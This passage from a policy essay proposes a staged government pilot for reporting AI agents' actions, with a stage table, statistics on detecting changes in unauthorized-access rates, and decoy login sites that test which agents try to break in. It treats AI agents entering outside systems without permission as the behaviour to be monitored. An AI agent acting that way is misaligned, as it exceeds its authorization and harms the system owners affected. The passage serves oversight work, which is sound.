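A narrower way to find attackers would be for the government to send a suspicious pattern to all the companies at once and have them search their own records, as banks do when FinCEN sends them a suspect's name. LawAI also suggests that California send confidential alerts to developers whose systems share a weakness. Neither method would find a pattern that nobody has thought to look for.

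### A design that could start small

An agency could test a feed of AI agents' actions before committing to a large system. The lengths and pass marks in this plan are suggestions.

| Stage | Length | Work | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3 months | Publish one question and name the official who will act on the answer | The official can say which answer would change a decision |
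| Pilot | 6 months | Three companies answer the question from the logs they already keep | Their data includes at least 95% of the agency's test cases |
| Common format | 6 months | Agree on about a dozen fields | Companies classify 90% of a shared set of cases the same way |
| Regular reports | 2 years | Companies send monthly totals and keep the logs behind them | The agency publishes what it used |
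| Review | 3 months | Drop or renew each field | Fields that nobody used lapse |

Governments could start by asking whether agents enter outside systems without permission more often after a company releases a new model. If the rate is one in 100,000 tasks and a company's agents do 10 million tasks a month, the company should record about 100 cases a month. Two months' counts could easily differ by 25 cases by chance, so officials could not distinguish a 10% rise from chance, but they could clearly detect a doubling, and the named official could then request the logs.

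The pilot would check the companies' answers against test cases. Staff could set up decoy websites with login pages, use ordinary accounts to give agents tasks that lead there, and record which agents try to get in. If a company's data omits these attempts, the agency will find out before it pays for a database. Companies that volunteer may have better logs than their rivals, so at least one of the three should not have volunteered.

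If the agency settles the format after the pilot, it can drop fields that proved useless. Waiting much longer would risk repeating the CFTC's experience with swaps. The fields should include the company's legal identifier, codes for the agent and the task, the model and monitor versions, the time, the kind of action, and whether the user had approved it.

A named team of perhaps eight people should work on the question from the first day, with engineers, a statistician, an investigator and a lawyer. If the agency can't fill these jobs, it should not collect more data, because nobody would read it.

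The published measure should count decisions as well as searches, because someone may open a record and find it useless. For each field, the agency could publish how many inquiries, warnings or rule changes relied on it that year. Officials might exaggerate these numbers to protect a favorite field, so an outside auditor should check a few of them.

After two years, any field without a recorded use would lapse unless the agency publicly justified keeping it. A field meant for rare emergencies could be worth having even if it went unused for a decade, but companies can usually keep that information in their own logs until someone needs it.
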